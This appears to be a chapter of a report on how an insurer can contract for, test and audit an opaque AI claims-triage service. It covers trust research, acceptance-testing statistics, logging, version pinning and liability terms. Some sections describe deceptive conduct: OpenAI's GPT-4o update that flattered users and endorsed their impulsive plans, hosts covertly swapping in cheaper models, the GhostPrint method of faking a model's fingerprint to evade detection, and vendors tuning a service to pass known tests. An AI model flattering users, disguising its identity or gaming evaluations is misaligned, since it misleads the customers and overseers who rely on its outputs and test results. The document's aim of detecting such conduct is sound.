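Encouragingly for the insurer, an incomplete figure can help a great deal. A vendor's measured error rate on household claims can be useful even if it explains nothing. But the experimenters guaranteed that two-thirds of lemons would show a low label. If vendors chose their own benchmarks and every lemon had one on which it scored well, the label would be useless. Prices were also fixed, so the experiment could not show good sellers leaving the market. And participants picked a new system every round, whereas the insurer picks one vendor and stays for years.

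### Contracts and trust in outsourcing

Companies outsourced computing to suppliers they could not fully monitor long before language models existed, and researchers disagreed about whether a detailed contract helps or harms trust. Some saw contracts and trust as substitutes, because partners who trust each other need little paperwork and a long contract signals suspicion. Others saw them as complements, because drafting a contract forces the parties to settle what they expect, and goodwill covers whatever they did not foresee.

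Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger's 2002 study of outsourced information services, *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, supported the view that they are complements. Managers with more customised contracts also reported more cooperation and open sharing of information, and the combination was associated with better performance. Jahyun Goo and colleagues (2009) surveyed South Korean IT executives about service-level agreements, which set measurable targets for a supplier, and similarly found that well-structured agreements were associated with stronger relationships. Provisions for future change were a partial exception, since they seemed to take the place of trust. Both studies relied on managers' own reports, and neither shows that adding clauses to a contract would increase trust.

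The suppliers in those studies could generally investigate a failure and explain its cause, such as a crashed server or a skipped backup. Much of the goodwill came from that candour. A triage vendor can be just as candid but able to explain less about its failures, so an insurer may wait a long time for trust to grow from shared explanations. The insurer can still judge the vendor's candour by the bad results the vendor reports without being asked.

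Recent evidence on AI suppliers is thin. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services between December 2025 and April 2026. Most of the interviews concerned staff using public chatbots without permission, which 26 of the 27 organisations reported. But several interviewees described AI features appearing in business software their organisation had already approved. One said vendors "were effectively turning [features] on", and another said this put the security team at a disadvantage.

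These customers had checked a supplier and a product, and their approval then carried over to a capability that nobody had assessed. The study counted no major incidents, and a few remarks by managers cannot show how common the practice is. The same thing could easily happen to the insurer if the vendor added, say, automatic fraud scoring to the triage service in the fourth year.

### Whether trust requires understanding

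*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) argues that explainability is not necessary for establishing that an AI system is trustworthy. Many people hold that a customer should not trust a system nobody can explain, and the paper reports that NIST, the American standards agency, has described explainability as necessary.

There is a good argument for NIST's position. A test shows how the service treated the claims in the test. To extend the result to next year's claims, the insurer needs some reason to think the service will treat them the same way. Suppose the model uses postcodes as a stand-in for old plumbing. It might pass every test in the insurer's home region and then fail when the insurer starts selling policies in a town of new houses. An insurer that had only tested the model would probably discover this failure from complaints, though someone who understood the model could have predicted it.

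Shen replies that trust concerns what a system will do, and that evidence about behaviour is enough to judge this. The quantity of interest is

P(the system keeps the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

where the evidence can include test results, trials on unfamiliar data and mathematical proofs. On this account, being able to run the model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and interpretability is neither. Doctors use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Heart patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop.

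The insurer could address the worry about new houses as Shen suggests, by testing the service on claims from the new town before selling there. But it would have to think of doing this, and Shen concedes that interpretability can help when data are scarce or when the contract is imprecise, as "Treat claimants fairly" is. A pacemaker also has a much narrower job than a service that reads free text, so a few weeks of checking covers far more of what the pacemaker will have to do.

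A larger difficulty is that Shen mainly discusses trust in a model and treats separately the insurer's situation, where a company with its own interests deploys the model to someone else. The vendor writes the system prompt and decides whether the insurer may run test claims. Even perfect test results would not show that the vendor will report the next fault it finds. Shen leaves out benevolence and integrity because a model is not a moral agent, but both apply to the vendor's managers, who are moral agents.

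Herrera and Calderón (2025) argue in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* that trust should rest on institutions. They advise removing whatever opacity comes from secrecy or poor documentation, limiting the use of systems that remain opaque, and relying on audits, certification and appeals for the rest. They note that citizens trust vaccines without knowing the biochemistry. That comparison is fair only where the institutions exist. Regulators examine a vaccine before anyone receives it, but the European Commission's draft guidelines do not class a household triage service as high-risk. The insurer would have to set up much of the auditing, certification and appeals itself.

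Testing therefore seems enough for the ordinary claims that make up most of the insurer's work, provided the vendor allows it. Understanding how the system works would help most with rare and new kinds of claim, where tests are few, but current tools are least able to provide that understanding there. Until the tools improve, it is sensible to send claims unlike the tested ones to a person.

### The comparison with human experts

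Human workers are not a transparent alternative to AI. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Similarly, a claims handler may refuse a claim out of irritation and sincerely believe the policy was the reason.

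Experts are inconsistent as well. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test at an insurance company in which two adjusters who independently valued the same claim typically differed by 43%. Insurers still trust adjusters because of their training and results, so demanding a faithful explanation from a model looks like a double standard.

One reply is that a model's errors spread differently from those of human handlers. Suppose that each of 20 handlers has a 5% chance of misreading the exclusion for mould, independently of the others, and that they share the mould claims equally. On average, 5% of those claims go to someone who misreads it, and the chance that more than a quarter do is about 0.03%. A single model with the same 5% chance gives the same average, but if it misreads the exclusion, every mould claim is affected. A colleague who took over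 a file from a confused handler would probably disagree with the reading and expose the mistake. Running the model again would repeat the mistake, and switching to a vendor that rents the same model might too.

Using one model for every claim also has advantages. The insurer can run the same claim through it 100 times with different postcodes, which it could not do with a handler, who would remember the file. Once someone finds a fault, a single correction applies to every claim. The model is therefore preferable to the handlers, but only if the insurer runs such tests.

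The objection about accountability is harder for the model's defenders to answer, because a claims handler who refuses claims carelessly can lose a job and a reputation, and a model cannot. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes that people who use opaque systems in war and medicine should see their role as like that of a dog handler. A dog cannot explain its behavior either, but its handler learns what it can do and remains responsible for what happens.

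Wood also distinguishes trust that a system is capable and reliable (performance trust) from trust that it is sincere and ethical (moral trust). A targeting system might hit enemy vehicles every time but ignore nearby civilians. A triage service could refuse claims quickly and consistently while giving claimants no benefit of the doubt. A service that passed more of the doubtful claims to human reviewers would look less capable in a sales brochure but might deserve more trust.

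The analogy makes clear who is responsible, but it depends on that person knowing the animal. A dog handler trains with one dog for months. The insurer's staff did not train the model, see only its finished recommendations, and may be working with a different model after an update. If the insurer made them responsible without giving them time to check files and authority to overrule the service, it would have someone to blame but little control over the service.

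### Whether explanations improve reliance

An explanation could still be useful if it helped handlers accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Studies from before 2025 disagreed. Sun recounts that Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that some explanations increased overreliance, while Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations could help people use AI more efficiently. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) attributes the benefit in the Vasconcelos study to explanations that showed where the AI might fail.

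Newer experiments use language models, whose explanations are far more fluent. A 2025 experiment summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) found that explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation was visibly inconsistent. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and adding an explanation did not improve it further. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people's trust mostly followed whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when its reasoning contained errors.

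The experiment closest to the insurer's situation gave people information that the AI lacked. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 participants screened job candidates. Each person decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had data on the candidate's education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which the researchers told them the AI did not have.

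In that second half, participants who saw only the recommendation agreed with it 77.3% of the time. Those who also saw the AI's reasoning agreed more often, 81.3% with a brief version and 81.7% with a long one. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, but by 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the long one. The effect is modest, and the participants were not professional recruiters. Still, a claims handler who has spoken to the plumber is in the same position, and a persuasive note could lead them to give the conversation too little weight.

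Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether people can spot wrong answers to examination problems too hard for them to solve. Each of 125 participants saw eight answers, half of them wrong, with one of five kinds of support:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
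| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support this only weakly. The reasoning text did not change how often people accepted wrong answers, and the one-sided argument raised acceptance by four percentage points. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 14 points. The apparent advantage of giving arguments on both sides also falls within that margin. Giving both sides is a promising idea for the triage notes but needs a larger trial.

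Across these studies, explanations more reliably increase people's agreement with advice than their ability to tell good advice from bad. Finding out who was right does improve that ability. In a later experiment by Jones and colleagues, a language model discussed four questions with each participant and was either right every time or wrong every time. It then argued for the wrong answer to a question that the participant had answered correctly and confidently. Among participants who had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation, 67% of those with the reliable model changed their minds, compared with 21% of those with the unreliable one. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the model's record had no statistically significant effect on how far people trusted it.

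The insurer's handlers work mostly without feedback. Suppose 300 of 10,000 refusals in a year are wrong and one in ten of those claimants complains. The handlers hear of 30 errors, so the error rate appears to be 0.3% when it is actually 3%. Trust based on this experience would be unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because it would depend on most wrongly refused claimants not complaining. If handlers who cannot see the recommendation decided claims a second time, their decisions would provide the missing feedback, as long as someone passed the results on to the people who use the service every day.

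## Contract terms and tests that stand in for an explanation

Blind second decisions take up handlers' time, and a bad result has no consequences unless the vendor has agreed to them in advance. A contract can settle both points without anyone knowing why the model produces its outputs, because its terms can cover what the service does, what the vendor records and who pays for errors. Suppose the insurer could renegotiate its five-year contract to include such terms.

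The contract could borrow from two public templates. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) gives public bodies standard terms for buying AI. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes them as non-binding. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a light version for systems that are not high-risk, which is probably the better starting point for household triage.

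The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, has a new clause for contracts to supply language models. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its own rules, effective 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow. An insurer lacks a government's bargaining power, but it can copy the clause's wording.

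### Selection

The insurer has the most bargaining power before it builds its claims process around one service. At this stage, it most needs to find out how well each vendor knows its own product.

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) scores a system from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, including transparency and "performance characterization", which is how well the system's performance is known. A vendor that has measured performance only on a task similar to the buyer's reaches level 2 on that dimension. Level 3 requires systematic tests on the buyer's task, with an estimate of uncertainty. Level 4 also requires measuring how well people do their work with the system.

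Suppose one vendor reports 96% accuracy on motor claims and another reports 93%, give or take one point, on 2,000 household claims. The first is at level 2 and the second may be at level 3, although its figure is lower. Both could be at level 1 for transparency. The insurer has better grounds to choose the second vendor, because it knows what it would be buying. Vendors can still score themselves generously on the scale, so the insurer should ask for the test report and attach it to the contract as a statement the vendor guarantees.

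### Acceptance testing and the rule of three

Before the service goes live, the insurer can test it on old claims. Suppose it is looking for one clear-cut fault, a recommendation to refuse a claim that the policy plainly covers, and finds none in 3,000 claims. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that all 3,000 pass is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

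(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. An error rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 errors in a million claims. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 cases without an error.

The bound means that a service with a rate above 0.1% would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%. The bound holds only under several assumptions.

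| Assumption | How it might fail | Effect on the 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| The cases are independent | The 3,000 files are 300 claims, each reworded ten times | The bound may be as high as 1% |
| The checkers notice every error | Handlers notice only 60% of errors | The bound rises to about 0.17% |
| The vendor reports every test | It tests 20 versions, each with a true rate of 0.1%, and reports only a clean result | At least one version has a 64% chance of passing by luck |
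| Future claims resemble the tested ones | A wet winter brings many more mould claims | The bound may be far too low |
| The service stays the same | The vendor changes the model or the system prompt | The bound describes a service that no longer exists |

A change in the mix of claims can do the most damage. Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 test claims involved mould, and the service gets 9% of mould claims wrong and everything else right. Its overall error rate is 0.09%, and it has about a 6% chance of getting all 30 mould claims right. If mould then rises from 1% of claims to 20%, the overall error rate becomes 1.8%. The insurer could guard against this by testing extra claims of the rare types and setting a separate error limit for each type.

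A test that allows no ordinary disagreements is unrealistic, since senior handlers disagreed with 12 of 400 refusals in the earlier check. The contract could accept the service if senior handlers disagree with no more than 12 of 400 randomly chosen refusals. A service with a true disagreement rate of 5% would pass less than 4% of the time, while one with a true rate of 2% would pass about 94% of the time. Handlers also disagree with one another, so two of them should decide the same part of the sample to show how much of the disagreement comes from the handlers rather than the service.

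Both public templates support such tests. The European Commission's clauses require the supplier to test against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and to do so in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the GSA clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the system as configured for its users. Zava recommends trying out that access during the pilot, because a demonstration on a separate connection to the model doesn't show how the real service behaves. The insurer should also keep its test claims secret from the vendor, which could otherwise adjust the service until it passes.

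### Logs and audits during operation

Rerunning a disputed claim requires a log of the exact text and images the model received, every instruction the vendor added, any documents the software fetched, the model's full version name, the temperature and other settings, and the complete output. At 10,000 tokens a claim, the text for 100,000 claims a year takes up only about four gigabytes, though photographs add much more.

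Under the European Commission's clauses, the vendor must keep the logs for the whole contract and hand them over at the end. This duty covers only logs under the vendor's control, so a vendor that lets its host hold the only record could comply and still have no logs to hand over. A contract for the triage service should therefore require the vendor to make its own record each time it sends a claim.

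For agents, the GSA clause also requires a summary of intermediate actions, the models used, the sources retrieved and the human reviewers' access, as far as the system records them. Zava quotes the clause's warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The warning is useful to copy because it stops both parties from later treating the summary as an explanation of why the model acted as it did.

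While a model version is still available, the vendor can rerun a random sample of each month's refusals with and without the postcode. If a complaint arrives after the developer has withdrawn that version, the insurer will still have an estimate of how often the postcode affected refusals that month.

An auditor can check the vendor's records and repeat its tests. How much more the auditor could learn depends on access to the parameters.

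| Question | With test claims and the vendor's logs | With the parameters as well |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the service wrong? | A fresh sample gives a rate | No real improvement |
| Do postcodes affect refusals? | Reruns give a rate for the files tested | The auditor can also alter the model's internal representation of the postcode |
| Is the vendor using the named model? | Invoices and answers give partial evidence | The auditor can score the answers against the model itself |
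| Would the same run give the same output? | Repeated runs give a probability | An exact repeat is possible if the auditor also has the settings, software and hardware |
| Why did the service refuse this claim? | No answer | A partial answer, at high cost |

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a rigorous audit requires more than sending inputs and reading outputs. An auditor with access to the parameters can search for failures more efficiently and look for behaviour that ordinary test questions do not trigger. The argument is strong for audits of dangerous abilities in a developer's newest model, but weaker for household triage, where most of the insurer's questions are about rates on its own claims, which the auditor can measure without that access.

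The European Commission's clauses allow an audit once a year and after any "Substantial Modification". The supplier must provide documents, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. The buyer always pays the auditor, and it also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for the costs of helping unless the audit reveals that the supplier has failed to meet its obligations. However, the buyer can audit only the company that signed the contract. A triage vendor can't let an auditor into the developer's offices unless its own contract with the developer allows it, and a small vendor will rarely get such a term.

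### Model changes and version pinning

Hosted models change even when the customer does nothing. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the study's first release, the March version correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers as prime, while the June version identified only 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a test containing only primes could not show a loss of ability, because a model that always answered "prime" would score 100%. The two versions might just have had different default answers.

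The objection was fair, but a change in wording or format can still break a customer's process. The study also found that far less of the June version's code ran as delivered, largely because the model had begun to put formatting marks around it. If the triage service started returning "decline" instead of "refuse", the insurer's software might fail to recognise the recommendation even though the service's judgement was unchanged.

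The usual protection is version pinning, in which the contract or a setting keeps the customer on one fixed version of the model. Pinning fixes the model's parameters, but the vendor can still edit its system prompt and the host can change its software. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that ordinary operations can break the link between a test result and the service a customer receives, even when the provider considers the model unchanged. A pinning term should therefore also cover the system prompt, the settings and any further training.

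Developers also retire pinned versions. Zava notes that on 30 September 2026 Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated 29 September 2025. That version lasted 14 months. If every version lasted that long, a five-year contract would need five versions.

Advance notice helps only if the customer can test the replacement before losing the old version. The GSA clause requires the vendor to make reasonable efforts to provide both versions at once for at least 30 days for a major version change and 15 days for a minor one. At 20 minutes a file, one handler would need about 18 working days to decide 400 refusals again. One handler could therefore finish within 30 calendar days, but would need a second handler's help to finish within 15.

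The GSA clause requires less of the supplier when someone else controls the retirement, as the developer does here. The supplier must pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. Zava would ask to see the developer's original notice. The insurer could add a fallback that the vendor controls. If the old version becomes unavailable before the new one has passed its tests, handlers would decide every refusal until it passes.

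Some of an old version's test results can be reused for a new version. Suppose the old version passed all 3,000 acceptance claims and the new one gives a different recommendation on 40 of them. Handlers need to check only those 40, because the other recommendations match answers already known to be right. If all 40 are acceptable, the same 0.1% bound applies to the new version under the same assumptions. Running the old version twice on the same claims first would show how many differences come from chance.

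The record from two years of operation carries over less well to a new version. In that time the insurer may have found that the old version misread the exclusion for mould, and the vendor may have fixed this with an extra instruction. The new version may not follow that instruction, or may misread a different exclusion. Nobody knows why the old version got the claims right that it did, so nobody can tell without testing which of them the new version will also get right.

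The definitions in a contract can also let a vendor change the model without repeating the test. Under the European Commission's clauses, a change counts as a Substantial Modification only if the supplier did not foresee or plan it in its initial assessment and it affects compliance or the system's purpose. A vendor could argue that a yearly model update was planned from the start. An insurer borrowing these clauses should state that any change of model version triggers the repeat test.

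### Changes that nobody announces

A host or vendor could cut costs by quietly sending some claims to a cheaper model. Tests for such substitution have improved. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* cites a method called LLMmap that could tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight questions. A provider that replaces the model for only one request in ten is much harder to detect.

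*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for that case. The tester sends 200 requests and uses the claimed model's parameters to calculate how surprising each word or word piece in the answers would be if that model had written it. Each answer gets a score:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An answer from the claimed model usually scores near zero. Honest hosts use different temperatures and default instructions, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first finds the temperature that best centres the batch's scores on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the host if there are more than any of a range of honest settings would normally produce.

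The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 hosts that the researchers treated as honest. When a substitute model answered 10% of the requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. The requests for one audit cost less than 16 cents. But when one older model from the same family answered 10% of the requests under ordinary user settings, the test never detected it, even with 400 requests.

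This test requires the model's parameters, so for a closed model only the developer or someone it authorises could run it. Providers can also evade detection. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) describes GhostPrint, a method that trains a weaker model to imitate the characteristic answers that identify a stronger one. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* cites an earlier study by Cai and colleagues, who concluded that software tests alone are unreliable against subtle substitutions.

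The insurer can detect a change in the model more easily than it can identify the model. According to *What the Middleman Delivers*, it can do so without knowing which model was there at the start by tracking "border inputs", on which the model is so nearly undecided that even a small change can alter its answer. The insurer could keep 20 borderline claims and run each one 100 times a month. If the service refuses one of them 50 times in the first month and 80 times in the next, the 30-percentage-point rise is well outside the margin of error of about 13 points. Testing 20 claims will sometimes produce a false alarm, so the insurer should repeat the test before accusing anyone. An auditor could also compare the vendor's log with the developer's invoices, which would expose a vendor that had bought a cheaper model but not a host that had swapped models itself.

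### Incidents

OpenAI's handling of a fault in April 2025 shows what a supplier can explain after something goes wrong. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI traced the fault to training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes that had looked useful individually. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard tests and a trial with users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

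This explanation was useful, even though OpenAI hedged it. OpenAI identified what had changed, why its checks had missed the fault and which test to add. It did not say why the model had praised a particular user's plan, but it did not need to know that to withdraw the update. A triage vendor could give the same kind of explanation if, for example, it had trained its model further on claims from a region where most leaks were gradual.

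The contract should therefore require an incident report that the vendor can write, covering what changed and when, which claims the faulty version handled, how someone noticed the fault, and what test shows that it is gone. If the insurer refuses 10,000 claims a year and a faulty version runs for three days, about 80 refusals need review, and a vendor with a log can list them the same day.

Under the GSA clause, suppliers have seven days to report a material change that makes the model less accurate or weakens its safeguards. Zava points out that the seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, so a supplier that doesn't check for changes has nothing to report. The insurer's own monthly tests would make it less dependent on that notice. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that contractors have 72 hours to report a material violation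 of the clause itself. The government may also suspend use of the model at any time. A right to suspend would be of little use to the insurer without enough handlers to take over the refusals, so it should work out beforehand how many it would need.

### Who pays for errors

Under developers' standard terms, the customer bears most of the risk of a wrong output. The table compares three providers' 2025 standard business terms with the two public templates.

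| Terms | Promise about accuracy | What the supplier covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The service will match its documentation in all material respects; no promise that outputs are correct | Claims that the service infringes intellectual property |
| Anthropic | None; the terms disclaim accurate or error-free outputs | Claims that authorised use or outputs infringe intellectual property |
| Google Cloud | None; the terms warn that outputs may be inaccurate | Claims that training data or outputs infringe intellectual property, with conditions |
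| EU clauses | Accuracy levels that the parties write into an annex | Claims over intellectual property, data protection or "equivalent rights" |
| GSA clause | Reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty | After termination for cause, decommissioning costs up to 25% of the affected order |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also generally limited liability to the previous 12 months' fees, though Anthropic has doubted whether such caps would hold against claims over its agents. Large customers can negotiate different terms. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that the clause takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting terms of service, an advantage a private customer would have to negotiate.

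If the service recommends refusing a valid claim, none of these terms requires the supplier to pay the claimant. The European Commission's clauses come closest to promising accuracy, but they treat a shortfall as a defect to repair. A supplier that misses the deadline in the audit report is in default, and the buyer can turn to the remedies in the main contract. It is unclear whether "equivalent rights" would cover a discrimination complaint over postcodes.

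The triage vendor thus deals with a developer that promises nothing about accuracy and an insurer that wants a firm figure. The vendor can still provide one by measuring its own service and pricing the risk. For example, the contract could allow an error rate of 2% and charge the vendor €500 for each wrong refusal above it. If a yearly sample of 2,000 refusals finds 60 errors, the estimated rate is 3%, or 300 errors in a year with 10,000 refusals. That is 100 more than the contract allows, so the vendor would owe €50,000. The margin of error runs from about 2.3% to 3.8%, so the parties also need to agree to base the payment on the estimate.

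If the vendor had to pay only for wrong refusals, it would have a reason to recommend paying every claim. The sample should therefore include claims that the service recommended paying, and the contract should charge the vendor for those the insurer should have refused. Such terms also depend on the vendor having the money, so a small company may need its own insurance to cover them.

### Exit

When the contract ends, the insurer needs its records more than the model. It should receive the logs before the vendor deletes anything, since complaints about old refusals will keep arriving. It could also require the vendor to keep answering rerun requests for six months, as long as the model version is still available.

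Deletion should include more than the uploaded files. Zava reports that the GSA clause covers "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", along with copies and backups, and requires written documentation of the deletion. If the vendor trained its model further on the insurer's claims, this requirement would prevent it from using that model for a competitor. Deletion would also make it impossible to rerun a claim, so the deletion date should come after the last rerun.

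The insurer's test claims and its handlers' decisions on them are the part of the record it can use with the next vendor, so it should keep them outside any supplier's software. OpenAI scheduled its own evaluation tools to close on 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic retired the Claude Sonnet 4.5 version. Zava warns that a customer could have to rebuild its tests in the same weeks that it needs them.

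### Promises a vendor can keep

The European Commission's clauses contain one optional promise that a triage vendor should refuse, because the vendor would be in breach from the first complaint. The promise's first part requires help explaining the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, which the vendor can provide. The second requires all the information needed to explain "how the AI System produced a particular output". The third adds the source code, the datasets and the reasons for choosing the model and its parameters. A vendor that rents its model has little of this, and even a developer that handed over everything could not fully explain every output.

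Other promises fail for similar reasons, but each has a workable substitute.

| Promise to avoid | Why the vendor cannot keep it | What it can promise |
|---|---|---|
| "We will fully explain every recommendation" | Nobody can recover the complete reasons | A log and a set of reruns |
| "The service is never influenced by postcodes" | Tests can only limit the likely rate, and other details may reveal the area | To remove postcodes from files before the model receives them, and to report regular tests |
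| "The model will stay the same for five years" | The developer can retire it | Notice, and handlers' decisions until a new version passes |
| "The same claim will always get the same answer" | Rounding and server load can change it | To run each refusal ten times and send any claim with fewer than nine matching answers to a handler |

In plain words, the vendor's main promise might read:

> For each claim, we will record the exact text and images we send to the model, the model's version and settings, and its full answer. We will keep these records for the length of this contract and give you a copy. If you question a refusal while that version of the model is available to us, we will run the claim 100 times unchanged and 100 times for each item you name, with that item removed, and send you all the results within ten working days. We do not promise to tell you why the model made a recommendation,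 and you should not treat the notes it writes as proof of its reasons. Every three months, your handlers will decide 400 randomly chosen refusals again without seeing our recommendations. If they disagree with more than 12, they will decide another 400. If they disagree with more than 12 of those, you may stop using the service for refusals, without paying for it, until it passes. We will tell you within five working days of learning that the developer will withdraw the version you use. We will not use another version for refusals until you have tested and accepted it. If the old version ends first, we will send every claim that might be refused to your handlers.

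The second sample protects the vendor from failing by chance. A service with a true rate of 2% would fail a single test about 6% of the time, so over 20 quarterly tests it would have roughly a 70% chance of failing at least once. At 20 minutes a file, the regular tests would take the insurer's handlers about 530 hours a year, or roughly a third of one full-time post.
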